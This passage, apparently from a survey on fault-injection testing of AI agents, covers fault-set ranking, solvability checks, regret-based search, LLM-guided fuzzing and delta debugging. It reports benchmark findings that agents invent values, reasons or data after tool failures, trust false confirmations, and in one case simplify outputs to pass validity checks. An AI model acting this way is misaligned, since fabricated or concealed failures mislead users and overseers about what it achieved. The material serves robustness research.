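In the replacement task, the four runs in the table didn't test {C}, {Q}, {C, Q}, {O, Q} or {C, P}. Each of these is a tested set plus faults at tools that the tested run didn't call. If 14 runs of each tested set produce no failures and no calls to the extra tools, the tester can rule out a failure rate above 20% for all nine sets, at the 5% level for each tested set. That takes 56 runs, compared with 126 for testing all nine directly. With four bounds, the chance that at least one is wrong could reach 20%. Running each tested set 20 times, or 80 runs in total, brings that chance below 5%.

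This argument uses only the list of tools that each run called, which the harness records exactly, so nobody has to work out which replies influenced the agent. If the agent sometimes double-checks the address with C, those runs count toward t, and the tester has to run {C} separately when the bound becomes too loose. The argument assumes that a fault stays invisible until the agent calls the tool.

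The bound also covers stale data and lost replies if each kind of fault counts separately. With four tools, four kinds of fault and at most two faults, each on a different tool, there are 113 possible sets, including the empty one. Suppose the agent turns to C or Q after a timeout, an error or a lost reply, but not after stale data. The search needs to run 49 of these sets: the clean run, eight single faults at O and P, 16 pairs at O and P, 12 pairs at O and C, and 12 pairs at P and Q.

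### Ranking fault sets by estimated failure rate

Even 49 sets at 14 runs each would take about 30 hours, so the order matters. Replacing the true-or-false clauses with probabilities gives a way to set it. For a tested set T and one added fault, the estimated failure rate is

f + t × q,

where q is the chance that the added fault turns a successful run into a failure. When q is 1, the estimate equals the upper bound. The search can set q in three ways:

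- If the tester has already injected that fault alone, q is the share of those runs that failed.
- If the known lineage leaves no other source for what the tool provides, q is 1.
- If the search knows nothing about the fault, q is 1/2.

Suppose the agent passes all 14 clean runs, calling C in one of them to double-check the address. With O down it fails two of 14 runs, and with P refusing bookings it fails four of 14. In every run that succeeds with O down, the agent calls C and P and never Q, and in every run that succeeds with P refusing bookings, it calls O and Q and never C. The untested sets of one or two faults then rank as follows.

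| Fault set | Built on | f | t | q | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {O, C} | {O} | 2/14 | 12/14 | 1 | 100% |
| {P, Q} | {P} | 4/14 | 10/14 | 1 | 100% |
| {O, P} | {O} | 2/14 | 12/14 | 4/14 | 39% |
| {C, P} | {P} | 4/14 | 0 | Not needed | 29% |
| {O, Q} | {O} | 2/14 | 0 | Not needed | 14% |
| {C} or {C, Q} | Clean run | 0 | 1/14 | 1/2 | 4% |
| {Q} | Clean run | 0 | 0 | Not needed | 0% |

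The two pairs the formula found are at the top. The rates for {C, P} and {O, Q} come entirely from P and O respectively, so running those sets would reveal little. The most informative test that a capable agent should pass is {O, P}, which the formula dropped after one success.

The 39% estimate assumes that the agent handles each fault as well in a pair as it does alone. If five or six of the 14 runs with O and P down fail, the assumption holds. If 11 fail, the two errors probably interact, perhaps because the agent gives up after the second. The true-or-false formula can't represent that kind of failure, because C and Q each work as a fallback when the agent needs only one of them.

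These estimates are rough, since four failures in 14 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 58%. The order of {O, P} and {C, P} could easily be wrong, but the gap between 100% and 4% is safe to act on. The search should update f, t and q after every batch of runs. It should also reserve a few runs for low-ranked sets, because a q of 1/2 is only a guess for a tool that the agent rarely calls.

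## Limits on faults that keep tasks fair and solvable

{O, C} and {P, Q} ranked highest by estimated failure rate. An agent with no source for the address, or with no working courier, can't send the part however well it behaves. A search that scores fault schedules only by how often the agent fails will favor such sets, because disabling every tool always makes the agent fail.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe the same problem in training. An adversary rewarded for lowering a learner's score has an incentive to build mazes whose goal the learner can't reach. In another experiment, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot, and the team gradually raised a cap on the adversary's strength over 300 rounds of training. Once the adversary could push as hard as the robot, the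 robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there, leaving it nothing to learn from.

Faults that make a task impossible are just as useless for measurement. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) tested agents that create issues and write reports in GitLab, a platform for software projects. In one condition, the harness revoked the agent's permission partway through, which blocked the task. All 288 runs in that condition failed, across three models and four recovery policies, so they couldn't show which policy was best.

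### What a failure model has to fix

A failure model for agents needs limits like Molly's ⟨EOT, EFF, Crashes⟩, and it also has to specify which faults a tool can have and what the agent sees when one occurs.

*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a framework that adds faults to existing agent benchmarks, is the closest existing example. It allows nine types of fault. Six, such as a timeout or a rate limit, return an error without running the call. The other three run the call but return partial, stale or wrong data. A run can have at most five random faults, with at most two in a row on the same tool. None of the nine types runs a call and then loses the reply, so the framework can't produce the double shipment.

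Testers also need evidence that a fault is realistic. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tied each of 22 types of disturbance to a GitHub bug report or a published study, and checked every report by hand. These sources show that a fault can happen, but not how often it happens or whether two faults are likely to happen together. A tester could justify making services O and C fail together if both read from the same database.

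Random recovery times make the result depend on luck. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, a temporary fault clears on each retry with a probability of 0.5, so one agent in eight still sees the error after three retries. Chen and colleagues avoid some of this by giving each run one of three scenarios. Either no tool is permanently down, one of several equivalent tools is down for the whole run, or every useful tool is. In the replacement task, O could be down in the second scenario, and both O and C in the third. The tester then knows in advance whether the agent should retry, switch or stop.

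Faults must also stop while the agent still has enough calls, retries and time to finish. A fault that clears after three attempts, for example, is permanent for an agent whose harness allows only three.

The model should also specify the exact reply that the agent receives. *When Tools Fail* (2026), which introduces the ToolMaze benchmark, reports that recovery rates were 37.15% lower for faults without an explicit error than for faults with one. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the reply marked the failure. Returning an empty address is therefore a different test from returning an error, even though both withhold the same data.

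### When no path is left

With O and C both down, the replacement task's verifier gives 0 to an agent that explains the problem and ships nothing. It also gives 0 to an agent that invents an address and ships the part there. The tester has to exclude this fault set or change the oracle.

A changed oracle could pass the run if no parcel is on its way and the agent reports in its last message that the part has not shipped because the address is unavailable. It should still accept a correct delivery, since the agent might get the address by asking the customer. This extra way to pass should apply only to unsolvable fault sets. Otherwise an agent could pass with O down by giving up without trying C. *AgentAbstain* (2026) similarly treats a tool failure as a reason to halt only if the tool lies on every path to the goal and has no safe workaround.

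*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tests whether agents report failures honestly. It contains 100 tasks in which a necessary step has already failed, for example because a file is missing or access is denied. Each task specifies what failed and what evidence a complete answer would need, so the score depends on the agent's honesty rather than its ability to work around the fault. In most tasks, the user also presses for an answer or asks the agent to conceal the failure.

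Rewarding an agent in training for reporting that it can't finish a task could teach it to stop too early. Chen and colleagues therefore included impossible runs in training but gave no reward for stopping correctly. AgentFaultBench offers some evidence for the concern. When an agent tried to finish too soon, the harness sent either a neutral reminder or a list of unfinished steps that ended with an instruction to report the task as incomplete if any required step remained blocked. GPT-4o mini's success rate was 8.33 percentage points lower with the list than with the reminder. In all 20 cases where only the neutral reminder led to success, the obstacle was a temporary rate limit, and the agent made no further tool calls after receiving the list. In a separate experiment on the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol, there were 17 pairs of runs in which only the reminder led to success and none in which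 only the list did. The list had several parts, so the instruction to report may not have been the cause.

The lineage formula can help decide which fault sets to exclude. In the replacement task, the seven sets that satisfy it disable every known path, so an agent that fails under them has probably done nothing wrong. But the formula contains only the paths that the tested agent has used, so another agent might still find a path under those seven sets. Failures under the other nine sets are more interesting because a known path remains.

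### Checking that the task can be solved

The easiest check is a successful run without faults. He and colleagues ran a faulted case on an agent only after that agent had solved the same task without the fault. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* kept only tasks that came with a working reference sequence of calls. Both checks remove broken tasks, but neither covers the faults. The replacement task passes both but is still impossible with O and C down.

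A stronger check runs a scripted solution under the same faults. Four AgentFaultBench tasks show why this matters. In each, the agent had to create an issue and write a report, and one had to refer to the other. The fault rejected the first three writes. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both at low reasoning effort, passed all 12 clean runs and failed all 12 faulted runs. An audit then found that the harness allowed only three attempts at the same write. The second write depended on the first, so the agent needed a fourth attempt to get anything through.

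Gupta raised the limit to four attempts, and eight scripted runs under the fault then succeeded. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 still failed all 12 of their faulted runs each, stopping after two or three rejections with three to six of their 12 model calls left. Gemini 4 Argon failed all 11 faulted runs whose outcome was known. Without the scripted runs, a tester might have concluded that the task was still impossible.

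A script can succeed on a task that the agent can't solve if it contains information the agent doesn't have. For example, a script with the customer's address in its code would succeed with O and C down. A script can also fail on a solvable task, because it tries only one route. In other AgentFaultBench tasks, the issue and the report didn't depend on each other. Agents that kept trying to create the issue hit the three-attempt limit, while others spread the three rejections over both writes and finished.

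A second agent's success is good evidence that a task is solvable because that agent can have the same information as the first. It must also have the same tools and time limits, and it may have guessed the address. Failure by other agents is much weaker evidence. An agent that can solve a task 10% of the time has a 23% chance (0.9¹⁴) of failing 14 runs in a row. Human judgement isn't certain either. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) made tasks infeasible by removing tools that seemed critical. People checked 283 of these tasks and confirmed over 94% as infeasible, which leaves up to 16 that an agent might still have solved.

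### Regret

Dennis and colleagues build the comparison with another agent into the search. Their method, PAIRED, trains an adversary that designs environments, a protagonist (the agent under training) and an antagonist (a second agent allied with the adversary). The adversary maximises regret, which for an environment θ is

Regret(θ) = U(π_A, θ) − U(π_P, θ).

Here U is the total reward, π_A is the antagonist's policy and π_P is the protagonist's. In a fault search, θ would be the fault schedule, π_P the tested agent and π_A a stronger one. Suppose the two agents pass the replacement task at these rates.

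| Tools that fail | Stronger agent | Tested agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| O | 95% | 86% | 0.09 |
| O and P | 90% | 61% | 0.29 |
| O and C | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A search for the highest failure rate would return O and C, while a search for the highest regret would return O and P, where the tested agent has something to learn.

As the protagonist masters easy environments, the adversary has to find harder ones. Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes that people had designed. On the Labyrinth maze, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of trials, agents trained against a purely hostile adversary in 10%, and agents trained on random mazes in none. On another maze, the rates were 18%, 0% and 0%, in the same order.

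They also prove that if some policy succeeds in every solvable environment, then a policy that minimises worst-case regret does too. The proof assumes that the reward gap between success and failure is larger than any difference in reward among successes or among failures, which is true of a pass-or-fail score. They prove separately that PAIRED's protagonist minimises worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist have jointly found their best response, but training may not reach one.

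Regret shows that a task is solvable only if the stronger agent can solve it. On AgentFaultBench's repaired tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both failed every faulted run, so the regret between them is zero, even though the script had shown that the tasks were solvable.

Chance can have the opposite effect. PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best run minus the protagonist's average run. Suppose the two agents are identical and each passes half the time. With four runs each, the antagonist passes at least once 94% of the time, so the estimate averages 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44, although the true regret is zero. Comparing averages removes this bias but takes twice as many runs as testing one agent.

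Regret can also be high for a fault that no agent could reasonably handle. Suppose O and C return different addresses, neither reply has a date, and the agent can't ask the customer. An agent that always trusts C succeeds if O's address is out of date, and one that always trusts O succeeds if C's is. Either fault can therefore give a regret of 1, even though the tested agent can't know which address to trust.

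### Whether the evidence arrives in time

In SSCBench, He and colleagues test for this kind of unfairness directly by asking whether an agent can see evidence against a false tool result before it uses that result. The evidence must come from a source at least as authoritative as the false result, concern the same item at the same stage of the task, and be unaltered by the fault. Together with what the agent already knows, it must be enough to contradict the false claim.

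They record the step T_E at which such evidence reaches the agent and the step T_S at which the agent first uses the affected fact. SSCBench admits a case only if some legal sequence of calls under the fault gives

T_E < T_S < ∞.

The team keeps a recorded example of such a sequence, called a witness, for every case. The witness doesn't have to finish the task, but it can't be a clean run, which has no false result for the evidence to contradict.

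The benchmark has 30 cases for each of four faults, based on simulated shop and airline tasks. Three faults alter what the agent reads by moving a trip's return date earlier, changing the type of payment on a booking, or replacing the option chosen for an ordered item, such as its colour. In the fourth, the suppressed reservation change, the tool confirms an update it never made. Five model configurations produced 1,191 faulted runs. The main analysis uses only the first run of each case by each configuration.

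| Fault | Evidence before first use | Evidence after first use | No evidence seen | Runs that relied on the false result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return date | 149 | 0 | 0 | 149 of 149 |
| Payment type | 150 | 0 | 0 | 89 of 150 |
| Item option | 40 | 49 | 2 | 47 of 58 |
| Suppressed change | 57 | 27 | 57 | 101 of 141 |

(The item-option count in the last column leaves out control cases.)

The evidence about dates and payments came in the same reply as the false value. Every agent still accepted the false return date, although the outbound flight contradicted it. An agent may therefore miss a conflict even when the evidence is in view.

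For the suppressed change, the agent had to look up the reservation again to see the evidence. The agent relied on the false confirmation in 101 runs, including 17 of the 57 in which it saw the evidence first and all 84 in which it saw the evidence afterward (27 runs) or never (57 runs). The difference is partly inevitable, since an agent that doesn't check has only the confirmation to go on. It also doesn't prove that seeing the evidence prevented errors, because agents that check may be more careful in other ways.

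GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation in time in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw it in 30 runs. In a paired test, removing a cue to read the reservation back cut the number of such checks from 61 to 18 in 115 runs, and the number of runs that relied on the false confirmation rose from 76 to all 115. A small change to the interface can therefore make the same fault look much more damaging.

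Correcting a mistake later is a separate skill. Of the 27 runs that saw the evidence late, 26 had stopped endorsing the false claim by the end, but a late correction doesn't undo an action already taken. Of the 17 that saw it before their error, 14 still endorsed the claim at the end.

Human reviewers labelled 120 of the runs, and the automatic labels matched theirs on 111 of 120 judgements of reliance and 66 of 70 judgements of timing. General-purpose methods did worse, and the best two that the team ran on all four faults found the exact step of the first error only about half the time. A training reward based on such a method could penalise the wrong step.

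In the replacement task, a false confirmation from courier P is a fair test if the agent can look up its bookings with P. If P offers no lookup and nothing else shows whether the booking exists, the tester should exclude the fault, because a careful agent and a careless one would see the same replies.

### How the error reaches the agent

Agents can behave differently even after an explicit error, depending on how the harness presents it. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) sorted errors by the correct response. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary error, change it if the error names a correction, and stop and tell the user if access is denied. Errors such as a missing file have no single correct response.

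They then varied the conversation around the error. In one version, they removed the failed call and added a note describing it, with advice on what to do next. In another, they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message. When Llama-3.3-70B met an error it couldn't fix, it stopped correctly 95% of the time with the original conversation, 2% with the failed call removed and 100% with the call kept. Most of the difference between the two versions came from two Llama models. Without those models, the difference was at most 0.2 percentage points on average.

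Woo and colleagues also built the better version into the software that runs the model. This raised success on explicit errors in ToolMaze by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on the tasks from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. The gains combine the effects of the advice and its position. A pass on a permanent ToolMaze fault means only that the model stopped.

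The change had its clearest effect on reporting when a data service refused a coding agent access. All 12 runs with the change reported the problem, compared with seven of 12 without it, where the other five wrote a result file with invented data. The sample is small, and the models tested were all open models that always chose the most likely next word. Still, a tester who compares two agents with O and C down should present the errors to both in the same way.

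### Testing on faults left out of training

A failure model can also reserve some fault types for testing. AgentRobustBench trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 16 types of disturbance that a tester can write into a task in advance, such as reworded descriptions, misleading tool names and duplicate tools. It held out six faults that occur while a tool runs, including timeouts, rate limits and authentication errors. The test replaced the reply to the model's first tool call with an error and scored what the model did next.

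The model trained on undisturbed tasks lost 0.315 in accuracy under the held-out faults. The version trained on disturbed tasks lost 0.231, about 27% less, and was almost as accurate on clean tasks. Zhou and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to more persistent retrying. Failures with no second call fell from 380 to about 240, while failures with a wrong call rose from 428 to about 460.

The improvement is smaller when measured from the original model, before either kind of training. That model lost 0.237, so training on undisturbed tasks widened the gap and training on disturbed tasks brought it back to about where it started. Accuracy under the held-out faults was 0.371 for the original model, 0.323 after training on undisturbed tasks and 0.412 after training on disturbed tasks.

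The test also gives full credit for retrying after an authentication error, though Woo and colleagues would want the agent to stop and tell the user. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from a habit that would be wrong if O refused access permanently. A fairer test for the replacement task would hold out both a temporary timeout and a permanent refusal at O, and check that the trained agent retries after the timeout and switches to C after the refusal.

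## Language models that propose inputs and faults

Once the tester has chosen which faults to allow, something still has to write the faulty replies. A timeout has no content to write, but stale data from the orders service O needs a complete, well-formed reply with a previous address for the customer. Random edits to the true reply would almost never produce one. Fuzzers have the same problem with structured inputs. A random change to a C program usually makes the compiler reject it early, so the fuzzer rarely tests the compiler's later stages.

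Language models can write text that is both valid and meaningful, and researchers use them in testing in three ways. A model can write or edit individual inputs. It can write a generator, which is a program that then produces inputs without the model's help. Or it can propose a fault and predict how that fault will break the system.

### Writing individual inputs

In *Large Language Model guided Protocol Fuzzing*, Meng, Mirchev and colleagues (2024) added GPT-3.5 to the protocol fuzzer AFLNet. Their tool, ChatAFL, first prompts the model for a template of each message type, with gaps where the values go, and then mostly mutates the values. It also uses the model to add missing message types to the recorded sessions. If 512 sequences in a row find nothing new, which takes about ten minutes, ChatAFL shows the model the recent exchange and asks for a message that would move the server to another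 state.

The team checked these steps on the video-streaming server Live555, whose protocol has a 92-page specification. Two researchers spent eight hours extracting the correct templates by hand. The model's templates matched theirs for nine of the ten message types. For the tenth, 15 of its 50 answers omitted an optional field. The model also produced two message types that don't exist, once each, so ChatAFL repeats the question and keeps the majority answer.

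When the model added 100 messages to recorded sessions, it put 99 where the protocol allows them, but the Live555 server accepted only about 55%. Another 20% used functions that Live555 lacks, and 25% had the wrong session number, which the server assigns during the run. The server accepted the messages in this last group once the prompt included its earlier replies. A model that writes faulty tool replies would also need to see earlier replies to get booking numbers right.

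ChatAFL covered 48% more state transitions than AFLNet but only 5.8% more code. It found nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, three of which AFLNet also found. ChatAFL's templates work only for text protocols, and *APFuzz* extends the idea to binary ones.

*Fuzz4All* (Xia, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2023) uses language models to write whole programs that test compilers and similar tools. GPT-4 condenses the documentation into several candidate prompts, and a short trial picks the best. A smaller model, StarCoder, then writes the test programs, because using GPT-4 for this would cost too much. A fixed prompt produces many similar programs, so each round adds an earlier program to the prompt, along with an instruction, such as to mutate that program. Fuzz4All covered 36.8% more code on average than the best earlier tools for nine systems. It found 98 bugs, 64 of which developers have confirmed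 as previously unknown.

Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing*, connected a model to the mutation loop of AFL++. The fuzzer queues inputs for the model, which returns a short analysis and a mutated version of each. AFL++ uses its own mutations whenever no reply is ready. The team tested four open-weight models without further training, with prompts containing zero, one or three examples.

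After four hours, the best of the three prompts for Llama 3.3 gave higher branch coverage than plain AFL++ on five of the 26 targets in the results, tied on one and did worse on 20. Some of the gaps were large, as on the database SQLite, where AFL++ covered 63.3% of branches and the model-assisted version 26.91%. The lower figure was the same for all three prompts, after one hour and after four, so the fuzzer had probably stalled on its starting files. The result may reflect a problem in the connection between the two programs more than the quality of the mutations.

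About 35% of the requests to the model timed out. For most targets, 70–80% of the replies had the required format, and the rest were largely unusable. Some replies repeated earlier ones, especially when the prompt contained three examples. The team set the temperature to 0 to make the output repeatable, and this setting may have added to the repetition. Targets with fewer repeats tended to have higher coverage, although the targets also differed in difficulty.

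Newer models would probably make fewer format errors, but speed would still be a problem. AFL++ can run more than 3,000 inputs a second, or about 43 million in four hours, so a model reply that takes several seconds has to be as useful as thousands of ordinary mutations. When the program under test is an agent, one model call to propose a fault schedule adds little, because the tests themselves need many more. A clean run of the replacement task needs at least three calls to the agent's model, for the address, the booking and the final message, so testing one schedule 14 times takes at least 42.

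### Writing generators

A generator written by a language model can produce many inputs without further calls to the model. In *Fuzzing with Agents?*, Vikram (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a terminal, the source code of a Java library, and up to an hour to write a generator for it. The agent could try the generator in two-minute fuzzing sessions, look at the inputs and revise the code. Each finished generator then ran for three hours. Vikram ran the whole experiment five times on each of seven libraries.

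The best of three versions of the agent covered significantly more branches than a human-written generator on four of the seven. The largest gain was 148%, on a compression library, but the human-written generator there was a weak baseline. It produced purely random bytes, while the agents' generators built valid compressed files.

On BCEL, a library that processes Java bytecode, the agents' generators covered 54% fewer branches than the human-written one. The human author had used the library's own functions to build valid class files. The agents had been given the source code containing those functions, but they wrote the files byte by byte, and the library often rejected these files early.

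Vikram also ran every generator with and without coverage guidance. Guidance raised the coverage of the human-written generators by 40% on average, with a significant gain on all seven libraries. It changed the coverage of the agents' generators by between −0.1% and 2% on average, and never significantly. Five repetitions could miss a small gain, but the difference between the human-written and agents' generators is clear. As in Zalewski's tests on GNU patch, feedback helped most where the inputs were poor.

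A fault search for agents still needs feedback, because a timeout is valid wherever the harness injects it and the hard part is choosing which call to disturb. A generator would help more with silent faults. For the replacement task, it could take a customer's record and return an earlier address with a matching date, and a tester could check the generator once instead of every reply.

The simplest version of the agent cost $7.54 per generator. At the average speed on Rhino, a JavaScript interpreter, three hours gave about 1.2 million inputs, so the language model cost less than a thousandth of a cent per input. Over 300 agent runs, the same generator would still be cheap, at 2.5 cents per run.

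A generator can also favor valid inputs too heavily. On a JavaScript compiler, one version of the agent responded to missing important branches by simplifying its programs so that more would compile. The programs became less varied, and coverage fell in three of five repetitions. A tester who rewards a proposer only for valid faults could get the same result.

Training data may explain part of the success. All seven targets are public, and Vikram can't rule out that the model had seen their source code. The sampled generators didn't copy the human-written ones, however. ChatAFL also depends on published protocol specifications. A company's private booking tool would be a harder test, and its documentation would have to go into the prompt.

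### Proposing faults

*Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared faults written by language models with faults made by fixed rules. Both kinds changed the source code of OpenStack, software that runs cloud services, so they are programming defects rather than outside disturbances. The rule-based tool, ProFIPy, makes small edits such as deleting a call. The two models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, were fine-tuned on 5,007 real Python bugs and their fixes. For every function, the prompt was to inject "a single and realistic software fault".

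The harness allowed a model up to three attempts to produce a valid function that could run on the old version of Python that OpenStack needed. It then created a virtual machine, attached a storage volume and used both. It determined the outcome from error replies, tests of whether the machine and volume worked, system logs, and a record of whether the changed code had run.

ProFIPy's faults caused a visible or hidden failure in 19 of the 37 functions that all three tools changed, DeepSeek's in 18 and Qwen's in 22, so the language models had no clear advantage over ProFIPy. The kinds of failure differed more, especially in Nova, the service that manages virtual machines. The table covers the 20 functions in Nova that all three tools changed.

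| Source of the faults | Service crashed at start-up | Operation seemed to succeed, but the result was unusable |
|---|---|---|
| ProFIPy | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5 | 4 |

ProFIPy's small edits usually let the service keep running with wrong data. The models often rewrote several statements, and when the service broke, it stopped at once. Silent failures are more useful for testing agents, because agents cope worse with them. The difference may come partly from the set-up, since the prompt didn't specify a fault that keeps the service running, and the checks didn't limit the models to a single change. The counts are also small.

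One of Qwen's faults changed the error handling so that a request to attach a volume succeeded although the volume was unusable. ProFIPy could not have produced this fault because it could only delete calls whose names matched a pattern. De Rosa and colleagues recommend letting the model propose faults while ordinary code checks and runs them, and turning the useful ones into fixed rules that anyone can repeat.

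OpenStack's faults came from a fixed prompt that did not use earlier results. *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that proposes new tasks based on an agent's failures. A model called the Controller reads a sample of failed and successful trajectories and lists recurring mistakes, such as choosing the wrong version of a product or skipping a required confirmation. The Proposer then writes tasks that target those weaknesses, and the agent, called the Solver, trains on them. The cycle repeats as the agent improves.

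The Proposer starts from a sequence of tool calls that has already worked in the simulated shop and writes a customer request to match it. Each task therefore has a known solution, so a wrong diagnosis by the Controller wastes training time but doesn't produce an impossible task. The main reward during training is based on a check of the shop's database and of what the agent told the customer.

The team trained a model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on customer-service tasks from a public benchmark, with different customers and orders.

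| Training | Passes one attempt | Passes three attempts in a row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 43.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on general tasks | 69.0% | 47.4% |
| SENTINEL | 74.9% | 51.2% |

A version that had first learned from example trajectories had a pass rate of 74.3%. Training on general tasks lowered that to 68.1%, while training with SENTINEL raised it to 78.1%. The general tasks were fixed before training, so these results don't separate the benefit of targeting failures from the benefit of adding new tasks during training. SENTINEL changes the customer's request but leaves the tools working. A fault search could use the same cycle with fault schedules in place of requests, but it would also need other sources of ideas, because the Controller can diagnose only mistakes that the agent has already made.

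### A hypothesis for the replacement task

A prompt for the replacement task could combine the failure model, the clean run and the results so far:

> Propose one fault schedule for testing an agent that must send a customer a replacement part. A run passes if exactly one parcel is on its way to the customer's current address. Tools O and C return the customer's address. Tools P and Q book a courier and can list the bookings they hold. The schedule may use timeouts, errors, stale data or lost replies on at most two tools, and must leave at least one way to finish the task. Without faults, the agent gets the address from O and books P. Two schedules have already been tried. With O down, the agent used C and passed 12 of 14 runs. With P refusing bookings, it used Q and passed 10 of 14. Do not repeat either schedule. Give the fault and the call it affects, why it might make the agent fail, the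 calls you expect next, what the couriers' records will show if you are right, and a correct way to finish.

A good answer would be:

| Part of the hypothesis | Content |
|---|---|
| Fault | P stores the first booking, but its reply is lost |
| Reason | The agent switched to Q when P refused a booking, and may treat a missing reply as a refusal |
| Expected calls | O, P, Q |
| Expected records | One booking at P and one at Q |
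| Correct way to finish | List P's bookings, find the first one and stop |

The solver in a lineage search wouldn't propose this fault on its own, because a path through Q remains.

A language model helps mainly by choosing which faults to test first. Four tools and four kinds of fault give 16 single faults, so a search in random order would test seven or eight others on average before the one that breaks the agent. At 14 runs per fault and 2.6 minutes per run, that takes about four and a half hours. Each wrong guess by the model adds about 36 minutes.

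Before running the schedule, the harness can check that the failure model allows the fault, that the search hasn't already tried it, and that a script that completes the task correctly still passes. Schedules are easy to compare because each is a short list of tools, calls and kinds of fault, so the harness can catch repeats even when the language model words its reason differently.

The oracle has to stay separate from the proposer. A model that judged its own prediction might see the expected calls to O, P and Q and report a double shipment without checking the couriers' records. FLARE's behaviour categories have a similar weakness, because a model both writes them and decides which ones a run has covered.

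The search also needs feedback from hypotheses that turn out wrong, because a pass alone doesn't help the model choose the next fault. If the agent responds to the lost reply by listing P's bookings, the harness can add that new transition to the next prompt, which gives the model a reason to propose stale data from the lookup as a second fault.

A language model can also stop proposing faults while damaging ones remain, whereas Molly's search ends when no allowed hypothesis is left. The model may miss some of the same problems as the agent, particularly if the agent runs on the same model. A search should therefore include some schedules chosen by the lineage ranking or at random, and compare how many failures each source finds.

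## Reducing a failing run to the faults that caused it

Many of the schedules that break the agent will include faults that had nothing to do with the failure, whichever search method picked them. A random schedule might disturb eight calls when only two of the disturbances contributed to the failure. The developer needs to know which two but can't tell from the log, which records all eight and the wrong outcome.

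Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) automated this kind of trimming for ordinary programs in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*. Their method, delta debugging, repeatedly removes parts of a failing input and keeps each removal if the program still fails. In one case, the Mozilla browser crashed after 95 user actions, and the method cut these to three: opening the print dialog, pressing the mouse button on "Print" and releasing it.

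### Splitting, testing and refining

The minimising version of delta debugging, ddmin, starts with a set of changes that makes the program fail. For an agent, the changes are the faults in the schedule. The algorithm splits the set into n parts, with n = 2 at first, and then works through these rules:

1. Test each part alone. If the program fails with one of them, keep only that part and start again with two parts.
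2. Otherwise, test each complement, which is the whole set without one part. If the program fails with a complement, drop the missing part for good and continue with n − 1 parts, but never fewer than two.
3. Otherwise, split the set into twice as many parts, up to one part per change, and go back to the first rule.
4. If each part is already a single change and no test fails, stop.

Testing only a small part of the failing run removes a lot at once if the failure survives, but it often doesn't. Removing just that part and testing the rest is more likely to keep the failure, though it eliminates less.

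Suppose a schedule has eight faults, and the agent fails only when faults 3 and 6 occur together. In the replacement task, fault 3 could be an outage at O and fault 6 stale data in C. Together they would send the part to an old address. Assume for now that the agent always reacts the same way to the same faults. The table lists every test except repeats of sets the search has already tried.

| Test | Faults injected | Agent | What ddmin does next |
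|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Passes | |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Passes | Splits the eight faults into four parts |
| 3 | 1, 2 | Passes | |
| 4 | 3, 4 | Passes | |
| 5 | 5, 6 | Passes | |
| 6 | 7, 8 | Passes | Turns to the complements |
| 7 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Fails | Drops 1 and 2 |
| 8 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | Passes | |
| 9 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | Fails | Drops 7 and 8, then splits into single faults |
| 10 | 3 | Passes | |
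| 11 | 4 | Passes | |
| 12 | 5 | Passes | |
| 13 | 6 | Passes | Turns to the complements |
| 14 | 4, 5, 6 | Passes | |
| 15 | 3, 5, 6 | Fails | Drops 4 |
| 16 | 3, 6 | Fails | Drops 5 and stops, because 3 and 6 have each passed alone |

The set ddmin returns is 1-minimal, which means that the program fails with the whole set but not if any single change is removed. It may not be the smallest failing set, because the program might still fail with two changes removed at once. The algorithm doesn't check for this, because testing every subset of eight faults, for example, would take up to 254 tests.

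Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, a draft of the 2002 paper, shows that ddmin needs at most |c|² + 3|c| tests for a set of |c| changes, or 88 for eight faults. In the worst case, no test fails until each part holds a single change, which takes up to 4|c| tests. ddmin then removes changes one at a time, and each time only the last complement tested fails, which takes another |c|² − |c| tests. In the best case, one change causes the failure and every set containing it fails, so the search needs at most 2 log₂|c| tests, or six for eight faults.

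Most of the shrinking happens early. In one of Zeller's experiments, a million random characters crashed flex, a program that generates text scanners. After 494 tests, 2,122 characters remained, and removing one more took over 10,000 further tests. A tester limited to a few hundred agent runs should be willing to stop before the result is 1-minimal.

Reducing an input can change which failure it causes. Flex's input shrank to 2,121 characters when any crash counted as a failure, but only to 6,749 when the crash had to happen at the same place in the code. For an agent, a schedule that caused a double shipment might shrink to one under which no parcel ships at all. The test should therefore check the couriers' records for two parcels, not just whether the run failed.

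### Keeping a shortened schedule valid

Removing an event from a distributed system's schedule can make other events meaningless. For example, a machine can't be restarted if the event that first started it has been removed. *Minimizing Faulty Executions of Distributed Systems* (Scott, Panda and colleagues, 2016) presents DEMi, a tool that handles this problem when shrinking failing schedules.

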